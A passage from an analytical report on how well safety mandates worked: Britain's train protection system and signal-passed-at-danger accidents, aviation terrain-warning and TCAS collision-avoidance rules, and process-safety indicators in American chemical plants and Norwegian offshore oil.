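| Plain-line SPADs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding and buffer-stop accidents that ATP would have prevented | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Accidents that ATP would not have prevented | 36 | 11 | 2 |
| Train-kilometres (billions) | 8.55 | 6.75 | 10.01 |

Fatal SPADs at conflict points, the type that TPWS mainly targets, ran at about one per billion train-kilometres for 35 years, with no sign of falling. At that rate there should have been about ten between 2002 and 2019, but there were none. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 18,000.

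That calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, although it comes from only 15 accidents. A fairer test uses the share of all train-kilometres that came before 2002, which was 60%. If the risk per kilometre had never changed, each accident would have had a 60% chance of happening before 2002, and the chance of all 15 doing so would be about 1 in 1,900.

The accidents at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999 could bias the comparison, because they added to the pressure for train protection and also count in the "before" period. Without them, the chance is still only about 1 in 700, so something clearly reduced these accidents. At 95% confidence, the fall was at least two-thirds, which is consistent with ORR's figure of 85% but can't confirm it.

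### What else could have reduced the collisions?

The plain-line accidents are a warning against crediting TPWS too quickly. They were as common as conflict-point accidents until the mid-1980s, then stopped after a collision at Eccles in December 1984, although most plain-line signals never got TPWS. If the government had introduced a useless rule for plain-line signals in 1987, the same test would have made it look effective, with a chance of about 1 in 100 that luck alone explained the record to 2001. (That figure is a little too impressive, because 1987 is a date chosen in hindsight.)

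Whatever ended the plain-line accidents did not end those at conflict points, where eight more fatal accidents happened before 2002. A general improvement in drivers' attention should have reduced both kinds, so it is harder to explain the later fall that way. But plain-line accidents can't serve as a comparison group for 2002–2019, because they had already reached zero and could not fall further.

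Accidents that ATP would not have prevented, such as derailments on broken track, are a more useful comparison. Their rate per train-kilometre fell by 88% between 1987–2001 and 2002–2019. If conflict-point accidents had fallen by the same percentage without TPWS, about 1.3 would have been expected after 2001. The chance of none would have been over a quarter, so on this comparison alone, TPWS might have had no effect.

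The timing supports crediting TPWS, though. Non-preventable accidents had been declining since the 1960s, while conflict-point accidents had not, so there is little reason to expect the two to move together after 2001. The rate of non-preventable accidents was also already low when Southall and Ladbroke Grove happened, with only one in 1997–2001, the Hatfield derailment. The change at conflict points seems to have come later.

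The Train Protection Strategy Group names two other causes that came at about the right time: an industry-wide campaign against SPADs and the withdrawal of Mark 1 carriages. Evans's list allows a rough test of the carriage explanation. Of the 15 fatal conflict-point accidents, seven involved passenger trains that he classes as Mark 1. If we assume, very generously, that modern carriages would have prevented every death in those seven, eight accidents remain, and the chance of all eight falling before 2002 would be about 1 in 56. Passengers in modern carriages also died at Ladbroke Grove, and Evans found no statistically significant difference in deaths per fatal accident between Mark 1 and modern carriages.

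The campaign is harder to rule out because it covered the whole country and began at about the same time as the fitting of TPWS. If it halved the number of dangerous SPADs, and new carriages also prevented all the deaths in the Mark 1 accidents, the chance of no fatal conflict-point accidents after 2001 would rise to about 10%. The campaign and the new carriages could therefore explain the absence of these accidents without TPWS, but only if both were very effective.

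The best reason to credit TPWS is that investigators can see it work in individual cases. When a train passes a red signal and TPWS brakes it to a stop before the junction, they can tell what stopped it without looking at national trends. ORR says TPWS has prevented a number of potential collisions. Together with the timing, this makes it very likely that the rule saved lives, though how many depends on how much credit the campaign deserves.

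### Drivers who reset and continue

TPWS can stop a train, but the driver may not understand why it stopped. In the early years, some drivers assumed that the brakes had come on by mistake, reset the equipment and drove on past the red signal. This removes most of the protection, since the train is again heading towards whatever the signal was protecting. The industry reviewed the problem in 2004 after a series of such events.

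The rule also required the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) at certain speed restrictions, where the speed trap often stopped trains that were in no danger. The Train Protection Strategy Group worried that these unnecessary stops made drivers more likely to dismiss a necessary one. Brake applications at speed restrictions fell 39%, from 59 a month in 2004–05 to 36 a month in the two years to October 2014. Earlier analysis had suggested that unnecessary stops would have to fall by more than half to significantly affect drivers' behaviour. The group also planned a display with three indicator lights for new trains.

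In the industry's risk model, TPWS has a 2% chance of failing when needed. This covers broken equipment, drivers who wrongly switch the system off and a nominal allowance for those who reset it and continue. But when the group estimated the remaining risk, it assumed that the reset problem had been solved, and in 2015 it was still planning to add the cases that kept happening. An analyst can make a safety system look better by leaving out one of the ways it fails, as with the diesel generators in American reactors.

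### How to classify Talerddig and Elstow

On 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided head-on near Talerddig in mid-Wales, and a passenger died. One train should have stopped in a passing loop to let the other by, but it slid through onto the single track beyond and travelled about 1,080 metres too far. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 08/2026* (2026) attributes the overrun to slippery rails, the train's approach speed and two sanding systems that dispensed no sand. There was no equipment to keep an overrunning train off the occupied line.

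The Talerddig collision was the first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years, but whether it was a SPAD depends on the definition. The line has in-cab signalling, so there was no red light to pass, and RAIB wrote in its summary that the train passed its "authorised stopping position". ORR's statistics count a train that exceeds the limit set by in-cab signals as a SPAD, which appears to cover Talerddig. Yet in early June 2026 ORR still stated in its guidance that no SPAD had killed anyone on the main line since the 1999 regulations came into force. Either ORR did not count Talerddig as a SPAD or it had not updated the page.

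Evans's method raises a different difficulty because it classifies accidents by whether ATP would have prevented them. At Talerddig the brakes were already on and the wheels were sliding, so automatic braking might have made no difference, and Evans could reasonably class the accident as non-preventable. If it is counted with the conflict-point SPADs instead, there had been one such accident by late 2024, compared with about 12 expected. The chance of so few if the danger had not changed would still be only about 1 in 1,000, but the estimated fall in danger would be about 90% instead of 100%.

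A count of fatal accidents can also leave out dangerous failures. At Salisbury in October 2021, a train slid past a red signal on slippery rails and hit another train at a junction. Fourteen people went to hospital but nobody died, so the collision would not appear in a list like Evans's.

The Elstow collision of June 2026 looks like a plain-line SPAD, the first to kill anyone since Eccles. According to Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026), the train in front had stopped because a fault in its warning system applied the brakes, and the train behind hit it at 49 mph. The investigators' interim report in October described missed warnings and unrecognised alarms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*). If the signal had no TPWS, the crash is not evidence against the equipment, but it reopens the question of whether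 the rule should have covered plain-line signals. If the signal did have TPWS, investigators will need to explain why it did not prevent the collision.

The industry had considered wider fitting and rejected it. The Train Protection Strategy Group put the risk at plain-line signals at 0.29 "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year, a measure that counts a major injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth. At £25,000 a signal, even removing all of that risk would have justified equipping only about 630 of the 17,000 or more signals. The Elstow crash does not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. The estimate implies about three weighted deaths in the 11 years to 2026. Elstow, with one death and more than 160 injuries, comes to about two if all the injuries were minor, but would exceed the estimate's total if more than about 15 were major.

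### How much risk is left?

There are two competing estimates of the danger from train collisions, derailments and overruns. Evans fits a single downward curve to the fatal accidents since 1967. The industry's Safety Risk Model combines precursors, the likely consequences of about 130 types of accident, and expert judgement.

| Estimated deaths per year | Evans, from accidents | Industry model | Ratio |
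|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, without TPWS | 4.3 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| 2005, with TPWS | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2010, with TPWS | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2016, with TPWS | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Both estimates fell, but the industry's was always higher. Evans also estimated 4.1 deaths a year for 2003 without TPWS and 2.5 with it. The railway had only just finished fitting the equipment, so that 39% reduction must reflect an assumption about how well TPWS would work rather than experience, and it is not evidence that the rule succeeded.

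The record from 2008 to 2019 suggests that either both methods were too pessimistic or the railway was lucky. Evans's estimates for those 12 years add up to about 15 deaths and the industry's to about 30, but there were no fatal accidents of this kind. If fatal accidents killed four people on average, as in Evans's data, the chance of having none would be about 2% on his estimates and about 1 in 2,000 on the industry's. The industry figure is too low if its model assumes rarer and larger disasters. At 20 deaths per accident, 30 deaths would mean only 1.5 accidents, and the chance of having none would be about 22%. A model built from precursors can include the risk of a very large crash even if none has happened yet, whereas a curve fitted to past accidents mostly reflects the accidents in its data.

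Evans's approach has the opposite weakness, because every quiet year lowers the curve. By 2019 he estimated 0.17 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years. There have been at least three since: a derailment at Carmont in Scotland in 2020, Talerddig and Elstow. At his 2019 rate, the chance of three or more by June 2026 was about 1 in 10. That is too high to show that the railway has become more dangerous, but low enough to cast some doubt on whether the risk is still falling.

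## Terrain-warning and collision-avoidance mandates in aviation

Aviation's two best-known warning systems usually leave the action to the pilots, unlike Britain's train protection equipment, which applies the brakes itself. One warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground, and the other that they are about to hit another aircraft. Regulators made both compulsory but had to judge them differently, because terrain accidents were once common enough to count, while mid-air collisions were so rare that researchers had to simulate them.

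### What terrain warnings can detect

*Controlled flight into terrain* is an accident in which a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger. The 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 was one example. Seventeen days later, the FAA published a rule requiring ground proximity warning systems on large airliners. The FAA extended the requirement to smaller commercial jets in 1978 and to turboprops with ten or more passenger seats in 1992, according to its *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000).

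This older system uses a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. It warns pilots if they are descending too fast, if the ground is rising towards them too quickly, or if they are too low and have not set the wheels and flaps for landing. It doesn't measure the terrain ahead, so it may warn too late of a steep mountainside. It can also fail to warn pilots who are descending normally, with wheels and flaps down, towards a point short of the runway. It can detect that error only if the airport transmits a radio beam marking the correct slope and the crew has tuned in to it.

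In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, and 159 people died. The aircraft had the older terrain-warning system, but the warning came too late. In March 2000 the FAA required a look-ahead system on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and gave owners of existing aircraft until 29 March 2005 to install it.

The look-ahead system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. The version the FAA had approved by 2000 gives an alert about 60 seconds before impact and another at about 30 seconds, while the older system typically gives 20 seconds' warning or less. Crew and aircraft together need 12 to 15 seconds to react. NBAA cautions that an outdated map can cause incorrect or missing warnings.

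### Did terrain accidents fall because of the rules?

Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal terrain accidents a year before the 1974 rule and about two a year in the mid-1970s, according to NBAA. NBAA gives no traffic figures to turn these counts into rates, and the counts are small. If "mid-1970s" means three years, there were six accidents, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the old average. Chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in ten. The drop also came so soon after the rule that some of it may have happened before airlines installed the equipment.

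Many other countries had no such requirement, which allows a comparison. *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985), by Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, examines 17 fatal crashes of passenger aircraft into high ground between 1976 and 1981. All 17 aircraft should have had a warning system under international standards or recommendations, but nine had none, and the airlines had disabled it on two more to match the rest of their fleets. The Authority thought a warning would probably have given the crew a chance to avoid nine of those 11 crashes.

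The study does not give the share of all flights that lacked a system, which weakens the evidence that the systems help. Investigators knew what equipment was on board in 15 of the crashes, and 73% of those aircraft lacked a system. If 73% of comparable flights also lacked one, the figures would show no benefit.

The Authority saw signs that terrain accidents had fallen in the United States but not worldwide. *Did Technology Improve Safety?* likewise finds that they fell considerably in developed countries but remain a major problem in developing ones. But richer countries also tend to have better landing aids. The Authority studied nine other crashes in which aircraft hit flat ground or water, and in only one was the crew making a full approach with a radio beam to guide the descent. Better approach guidance could explain part of the difference between countries.

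Estimates of the size of the effect differ between classes of aircraft. AlliedSignal, which made the equipment, told the FAA that terrain risk among commercial turboprops fell by a factor of 20 to 30 after the older system became mandatory for them. The Volpe Center, a government research centre, estimated that the older system would have had a much smaller effect on privately operated turbine aircraft. It judged that this system could have prevented 33 of 44 terrain accidents in 1985–94, a fourfold reduction, and that the newer one could have prevented 42. These figures are reconstructions, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected that nobody knew whether the crews would have reacted in time.

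Terrain accidents also fell where no rule applied. American general aviation, which is mostly private flying, had 121 in 1991 and 68 in 1994, before the look-ahead system was on the market. Less flying may explain some of the drop, but the drop still shows how much accident counts can change without a mandate.

The best-known claim for the newer system is in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006), where Potter, an FAA official, called it a "stunning success" because no US-registered aircraft fitted with it had ever had a terrain accident. He did not say how many hours those aircraft had flown, but the FAA's earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect.

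The Volpe analysts counted eight American airline accidents in 1986–95 that the newer system would have prevented, or 0.8 a year. If half the airline fleet had the system from 2000 until the 2005 deadline, and all of it afterwards, the equipped aircraft would have been expected to have about three terrain accidents by May 2006 at the old rate. The chance of their having none would have been about 5%.

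For privately operated aircraft, the answer depends on what counts as a terrain accident. At the rate implied by Volpe's 42 preventable accidents, a fully equipped fleet would have had about five in the 14 months after the deadline, and the chance of none would have been below 1%. But NBAA reviewed the same accidents and found only six that could have been controlled flight into terrain, because it attributed most of the others to causes such as poor approach procedures. At that rate, the chance of none would have been about 50%. The FAA replied that accidents rarely have one cause and that these accidents still fitted the definition of controlled flight into terrain. This is convincing because a crew that loses track of the ground has usually made some other mistake first.

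In August 2013, however, a UPS cargo aircraft with the system hit the ground short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The system could still have a large benefit despite one such accident. According to Airbus figures cited by NBAA, the airline rate of terrain accidents fell by 89%, from 0.18 per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02 in 2019. These rates account for the amount of flying, but much else changed over those 20 years. For example, a new American requirement for crew-coordination training took effect in 1998, two years before the terrain rule.

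Even a perfect record for equipped aircraft would be evidence more about the equipment than about the mandate, because airlines had fitted or ordered the system for 3,338 of their 6,907 aircraft by mid-1999, before the rule existed. The FAA therefore excluded those aircraft from its estimates of the rule's costs and benefits. After it also excluded aircraft due for retirement, 2,709 remained, or 39% of the existing fleet.

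Suppose the system prevents 90% of terrain accidents in any aircraft that has it, and half the fleet would have it without a rule. Out of every 100 accidents that would happen with no equipment, 55 would still happen without the rule and 10 with it. The equipment prevents 90 accidents, but the rule prevents only 45 of them. The FAA's approach could also underestimate the rule's effect, because the agency had proposed the rule in August 1998 and some airlines may have bought the equipment early because they expected it to pass.

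### What warnings can and cannot measure

Since accidents are now so rare, a regulator might count terrain warnings instead. A genuine warning is a precursor, because the aircraft was dangerously close to the ground. It also shows that the safeguard worked, at least up to the point where the crew had to respond. After a mandate, the number of warnings will rise because more aircraft can give them, even if crews fly no closer to the ground than before.

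Crews don't always respond well to a terrain warning. In one crash the Civil Aviation Authority studied, the crew had 27 seconds of warning and added power, but turned without climbing. The warning stopped as they crossed a valley, and they hit the ground soon after. Another crew had 13 seconds and stopped descending, but then flew level until a wing clipped a mountaintop. A third crew reacted correctly but had only six seconds.

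These cases can't show how often crews respond badly, because crews that climb in time don't appear in accident studies. The Authority cites NASA data on American flights that a warning had saved, but gives no rate of genuine warnings per flight. It also worried about nuisance warnings, which happen when an aircraft is safe but its path meets the conditions for an alert. Pilots who often hear these at a particular airport may dismiss a genuine one.

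The number of warnings also depends on the software. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, tested a new collision-avoidance program on recorded flights and reported the results in *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). Encounters that triggered an instruction to pilots fell from 1,376 with the existing program to 572 with the new one. An official who counted each alert as a near miss would report a 58% improvement, even though both programs were tested on the same flights.

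A better precursor measure would be how close each aircraft came to danger, based on flight-recorder or radar data, whether or not a warning sounded. The share of warnings that crews follow could then be a separate measure of how well the safeguard works.

### Simulating collisions that did not happen

The airborne collision avoidance system, whose main version is called TCAS, picks up signals from other aircraft's transponders. If two aircraft are getting too close, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft have it, their units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It gives no such instructions near the ground, so it could not tell an airliner's crew how to avoid an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025.

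The United States required the collision-avoidance system on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1993. By 2005 Europe required it on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg or carry more than 19 passengers. Mid-air collisions were too rare to compare their rates before and after the mandates. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, a review for EUROCONTROL, notes the difficulty of having to "observe and count non-events".

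Researchers simulate the missing collisions instead. EUROCONTROL's 2022 study worked as follows:

1. The team collected more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries and picked out close encounters.
2. Where a crew had received an instruction from the system, the team removed its effect from the flight path, to recover roughly what would have happened otherwise.
3. From 22,876 encounters, the team built a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other, including their speeds, turns, climbs and miss distances.
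4. The model generated nine million artificial encounters, all with a horizontal miss distance below 500 feet.
5. A computer ran the encounters with and without the system and counted *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

Analysts usually assume that about one in ten near mid-air collisions would be a real collision. The result is a *risk ratio*:

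**risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it**

The numerator and denominator of the risk ratio both come from the simulation, unlike those of a rate ratio based on accident records. Without the system, the simulated encounters represented 3,835 near mid-air collisions. The existing version of TCAS had a risk ratio of about 4.9%, so fewer than 200 remained. The new program's ratio was between 3.7% and 4.2%.

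Two earlier studies used similar methods. *Final report on the safety of ACAS II* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006) covered Europe, mainly the upper airspace from about 29,000 to 41,000 feet. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used 500,000 simulated encounters typical of American airspace.

| Study | Conditions | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Raynaud and Arino, Europe | All altitudes, realistic equipment and pilots | 19.6% |
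| | Upper airspace, realistic equipment and pilots | 1.7% |
| | Upper airspace, both crews respond | 0.3% |
| | Upper airspace, only one crew responds | 4.4% |
| Espindle and colleagues, United States | Both crews respond | 1.59% |
| | Only one crew responds | 9.61% |
| | Other aircraft has no system | 12.29% |
| EUROCONTROL, Europe | All altitudes, every equipped crew responds | 4.9% |

An airspace with a low ratio can still be unsafe if its rate of near mid-air collisions without TCAS is high. In the models that Espindle and colleagues compared, the American rate without TCAS was about seven times the European one, so an American ratio of 1.6% would leave as many near mid-air collisions per flight hour as a European ratio of about 11%.

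The ratio also depends on assumptions that nobody can check well. In one European study, finished in January 2002, analysts had no firm figure for the collision rate without the system, so they tuned the model to produce three collisions per 100 million flight hours. The ratio also changes with the definition of a near miss. Carpenter mentions early simulations that could have given a ratio of 4, which would have suggested that the system quadrupled the risk, but only if near misses included aircraft that passed as far apart as 400 feet vertically and two nautical miles horizontally.

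### How much depends on the pilots

Raynaud and Arino based their assumptions about pilots on roughly 80 instructions recorded at four European airlines in 2001, 2002 and 2004. Crews followed about 90% of those that required a change of path. In a similar set from the early 1990s, researchers detected a reaction less than half the time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* states, however, that pilots often do not respond to TCAS exactly as expected, which reduces its benefit.

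The difference greatly affects the 1.7% figure. In 60% of the near mid-air collisions that remained in the upper-airspace simulation, both aircraft had the system and neither crew responded. These cases amount to about 1% of the original risk, as expected if each crew independently had a 10% chance of ignoring the instruction. But with so few recordings, the true chance could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. At 19%, both crews would ignore their instructions in 3.6% of encounters, and the overall risk ratio would rise to around 5%. It would rise further if whatever led one crew to ignore the system, such as a late call from the controller, made the other crew more likely to ignore it too.

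An aircraft whose crew ignores a collision-avoidance instruction can be more dangerous to others than an aircraft without the system. Under international standards from 1997, a new design had to achieve a risk ratio below 18% when the other aircraft had no system, but only below 32% when the other aircraft was equipped and its crew did not respond. The two units coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends, so if one crew does the opposite, the other may be following the wrong advice. In the later American simulations, an unresponsive crew was slightly less dangerous than an unequipped aircraft, so the effect of not responding depends on the software and the traffic.

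The European figures for a whole airspace come closer to measuring the mandate's effect than the figures for two equipped aircraft, which measure only the equipment's effect. The European figures compare an airspace where no aircraft has the system with one where every aircraft covered by the mandate does. They still include the effect of units that airlines would have bought without the mandate. They also assume that aircraft would get into the same dangerous encounters with or without the system. If controllers relied on TCAS and let aircraft fly closer together, there would be more such encounters, and the risk ratio would not include that increase. Under international rules meant to prevent this, air traffic services must keep aircraft apart as if none of them had the system.

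### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but the controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction.

Researchers call this *induced risk*, the risk of near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without the system. If the Boeing's crew had received no instruction, they would presumably have stayed level, and the Tupolev might have passed beneath them. In Raynaud and Arino's main simulation, all the induced near mid-air collisions followed this pattern, with one crew obeying and the other flying the opposite way.

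The accident did not show that the mandate was a mistake. In the study finished six months earlier, the expected risk ratio for European airspace was about 30%, including 4.5 percentage points of induced risk. The system would therefore prevent about 17 collisions for each one it caused. The figure of 17 comes from simulation, because investigators can identify the collision the system caused but not the ones it prevented.

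Simulations had also revealed a flaw in TCAS before the Überlingen collision. The system can reverse its instructions if an encounter gets worse, but the version in use in 2002 sometimes failed to do so. According to Espindle and colleagues, European researchers discovered the flaw in early 2000. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) dates a proposed change to the reversal software to the same year. In January 2001 two airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring people on board. The flaw is thought to have contributed to both that near miss and the Überlingen collision.

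A later European analysis estimated that this flaw and a second one, an ambiguous instruction that some pilots misread, could together cause a collision every three years. FlightGlobal reported that this rate was more than 25 times the tolerable one. Boeing asked for the corrected version to be optional, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, did not agree.

The average risk ratio barely reflected the problem. In the American simulations, the corrected version lowered the ratio only from 9.85% to 9.61% when one crew failed to respond, because encounters like Überlingen were a small share of those simulated. EUROCONTROL later acknowledged that its earlier encounter model had not adequately represented them. Researchers had to build a separate model that generated only such encounters, and the corrected version was clearly safer in that model.

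## Company-reported indicators in chemical plants and offshore oil

Most precursor counts in the oil and chemical industries come from the companies that run the plants. For years, many of those companies judged their safety mainly by how often workers got hurt. But most injuries come from things like falls and vehicles, so injury rates are a poor guide to *process safety*, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials contained.

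### Good injury records before two disasters

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record. Shortly afterwards, operators starting up a processing unit overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Insurance Journal (2012) quotes an investigator who saw an "eerie resemblance" between this accident and the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, had flown to the rig that day, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to missed work.

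Other figures at Texas City had been getting worse. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever", according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Yet unplanned releases of material rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same two years, the share of process safety tasks that the refinery closed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said the decline came after BP dropped this measure from its bonus formula. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

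After the explosion, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a process accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well". Its central finding, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, was that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for good process safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, also relied on injury rates. An investigator explains in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that OSHA concentrated on sites where many workers were hurt. OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

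Two disasters can't show that injury rates are useless in general, since many plants with good injury records never explode. In *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) ran a broader test by matching injury records with chemical accident histories at 1,086 American facilities for 1996–2000. Facilities that had suffered a death, an evacuation or other serious damage from a chemical accident had fewer routine injuries (2.6 per 100 workers a year) than the rest (3.5).

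Much of that difference reflects the type of plant. Poultry processors have many injuries and few dangerous chemicals, while the reverse is true of petrochemical plants. After adjusting for the quantity of hazardous chemicals on site, the researchers found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents (p = 0.14 for accidents that injured people and 0.09 for other serious ones). Only 53 facilities had accidents in the second group, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. There was also weak evidence that facilities with very high injury rates had more chemical accidents that hurt people. A low injury rate is therefore little assurance that a plant will avoid chemical accidents, though a very high rate may be a warning.

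### Four tiers of indicators

In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main US trade association, and the steelworkers' union to develop better measures. The outcome was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which reached its third edition in 2021. It has four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** releases of material with greater consequences.
- **Tier 2:** releases with lesser consequences.
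- **Tier 3:** challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening because the pressure rose too high.
- **Tier 4:** measures of how well people run the plant, such as the number of overdue inspections.

A release falls into Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it does certain kinds of harm or if more than a threshold quantity escapes within an hour. For a flammable gas released outdoors, the thresholds are 500 kg for Tier 1 and 50 kg for Tier 2. Suppose a pipe joint leaks propane at half a kilogram per second and nobody is hurt:

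| Time before operators stop the leak | Propane released | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 kg | Below both thresholds |
| 5 minutes | 150 kg | Tier 2 |
| 20 minutes | 600 kg | Tier 1 |

If the one-minute leak catches fire and burns a worker badly enough that they miss a day's work, it becomes a Tier 1 event despite its size. The tier therefore depends partly on luck, which American reactor analysts try to keep out of their scores. The third edition requires companies to weight events by severity, which helps distinguish bad releases from slight ones, but the weights also depend mainly on actual consequences.

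To compare sites of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by hours worked. Keim, who presented the system to the CSB for API, gives the rate as events × 200,000 / hours worked, where 200,000 hours is a year's work for 100 people. A refinery with three events in two million hours has a rate of 0.30. If contractors work another 500,000 hours painting the refinery and it still has three events, the rate drops to 0.24, although the danger from its equipment hasn't changed.

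In a 2006 guide, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the chemical industry's trade association advised companies to choose a pair of measures for each important safeguard. For an alarm that warns of an overfull tank, the leading measure might be the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time. The lagging measure might be the number of times the liquid rose too high and the alarm did not sound. If the alarm keeps failing even though every test is on time, the tests are probably inadequate. Managers who notice late tests before the alarm has failed still have time to act.

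### Norway's yearly survey of offshore risk

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, publishes one of the most complete sets of precursor measures in any industry. The project began in 1999, when companies and unions disagreed about how the industry's restructuring was affecting safety. Companies supply much of the data, and Havtil checks the incidents against its own records.

The survey uses 21 defined types of hazard event. Ten of them, including gas leaks, loss of well control, ships on a collision course and structural damage, could lead to a major accident on an installation. Analysts give each near miss a weight based on how many people it could have killed. The weights are fixed for each type of event and installation, but experts assess especially serious events individually. Havtil adds up the weights and divides by hours worked to get a *total indicator*, scaled so that 2005 equals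 100.

Havtil (2026) counted 32 such near misses in 2025, the same as in 2024 and down from a peak of 120 in 2002. (Havtil's press release gives 34 for 2025.) The number has been stable since 2013. The total indicator fell in 2025 and has trended downward over the long term, but it has levelled off in recent years. At onshore plants, indicators of potential major accidents were at their lowest recorded level in 2025, according to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025*.

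Offshore leaks of oil or gas at more than 0.1 kg per second fell from roughly 40 a year around 2000 to five in 2024 and five in 2025, and all ten of these recent leaks were below 1 kg per second. Such low counts make further progress harder to detect. At five leaks a year, a regulator would need more than nine years of data on each side of a new rule to detect a halving reliably. Using all 32 near misses a year, it would need less than two years on each side. Havtil advises readers to pay less attention to single years because the total indicator has become more sensitive to chance.

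Other parts of the survey are less encouraging. Companies regularly test their safety equipment and report how often it fails. In 2025 the average failure rate exceeded the industry's limit for several types of valve, including those that shut off the pipes connecting a platform to the seabed. For these shut-off valves, the three-year average failure rate in closure tests stayed above the 1% limit throughout 2011–2025. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

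Every two years, Havtil also sends a questionnaire to everyone working offshore. In 2025, 6,349 people replied, about a quarter of the workforce by hours worked. Fewer respondents than in 2023 thought that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe, even though the maintenance backlog was growing. Both results could be right, because companies also spent more hours on maintenance in 2024 and 2025, and the backlog may be concentrated on a few installations. Alternatively, workers may not see the overdue tasks, or those who replied may not be typical. Havtil publishes several kinds of measure because any single one can be misleading.

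Havtil takes the long-term fall in the total indicator as a sign that companies have become better at managing risk. This is plausible, but the survey can't show which rules helped, since it covers the whole Norwegian industry and has no comparison group. It also can't show that the indicator predicts disasters, because no Norwegian installation has had a major accident by the survey's definition since 1990. For structural damage, Havtil assumes that minor incidents are connected to the most serious ones.

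### Did the American chemical rules work?

In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The next year Congress ordered two new rules. OSHA's 1992 process safety management rule includes requirements for training, equipment maintenance and the review of changes to a plant. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1996 risk management rule added emergency plans, estimates of the worst possible release and a five-year accident history from each facility.

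OSHA forecast that its 1992 rule would eventually cut the risk by 80% and prevent 264 deaths a year. But the rule does not require companies to report accidents, so OSHA had no good way to check the forecast, and no credible evaluation of the rule by itself exists.

The EPA rule produced better evidence. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) compared the accident histories of 10,446 facilities that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–05. Each history covers about five years.

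| | First filing | Second filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 | −22% |
| Accidents that injured workers | 761 | 540 | −29% |
| Accidents with consequences off site | 325 | 305 | −6% |
| Accidents reported without consequences | 338 | 266 | −21% |
| Deaths | 32 | 47 | +47% |

Chance can't explain the fall in accidents with consequences, but a change in reporting might. Managers have some discretion over whether to report a minor injury, but they can hardly hide the evacuation of a neighbourhood. The accidents that were hardest to hide fell least, and the researchers concluded that changes in reporting probably explain at least some of the decline. Still, there were too few accidents with off-site consequences to rule out a real improvement. Under the Poisson model, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise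 of about 10%.

The increase in deaths equals the death toll at Texas City, and that one accident also dominates the financial results. Kleindorfer and colleagues valued the changes in deaths, on-site injuries and property damage at a net loss of about $2.7 million a year. Without 15 of the deaths, the same calculation gives a gain of nearly $19 million, still less than their rough estimate of $23 million a year in compliance costs.

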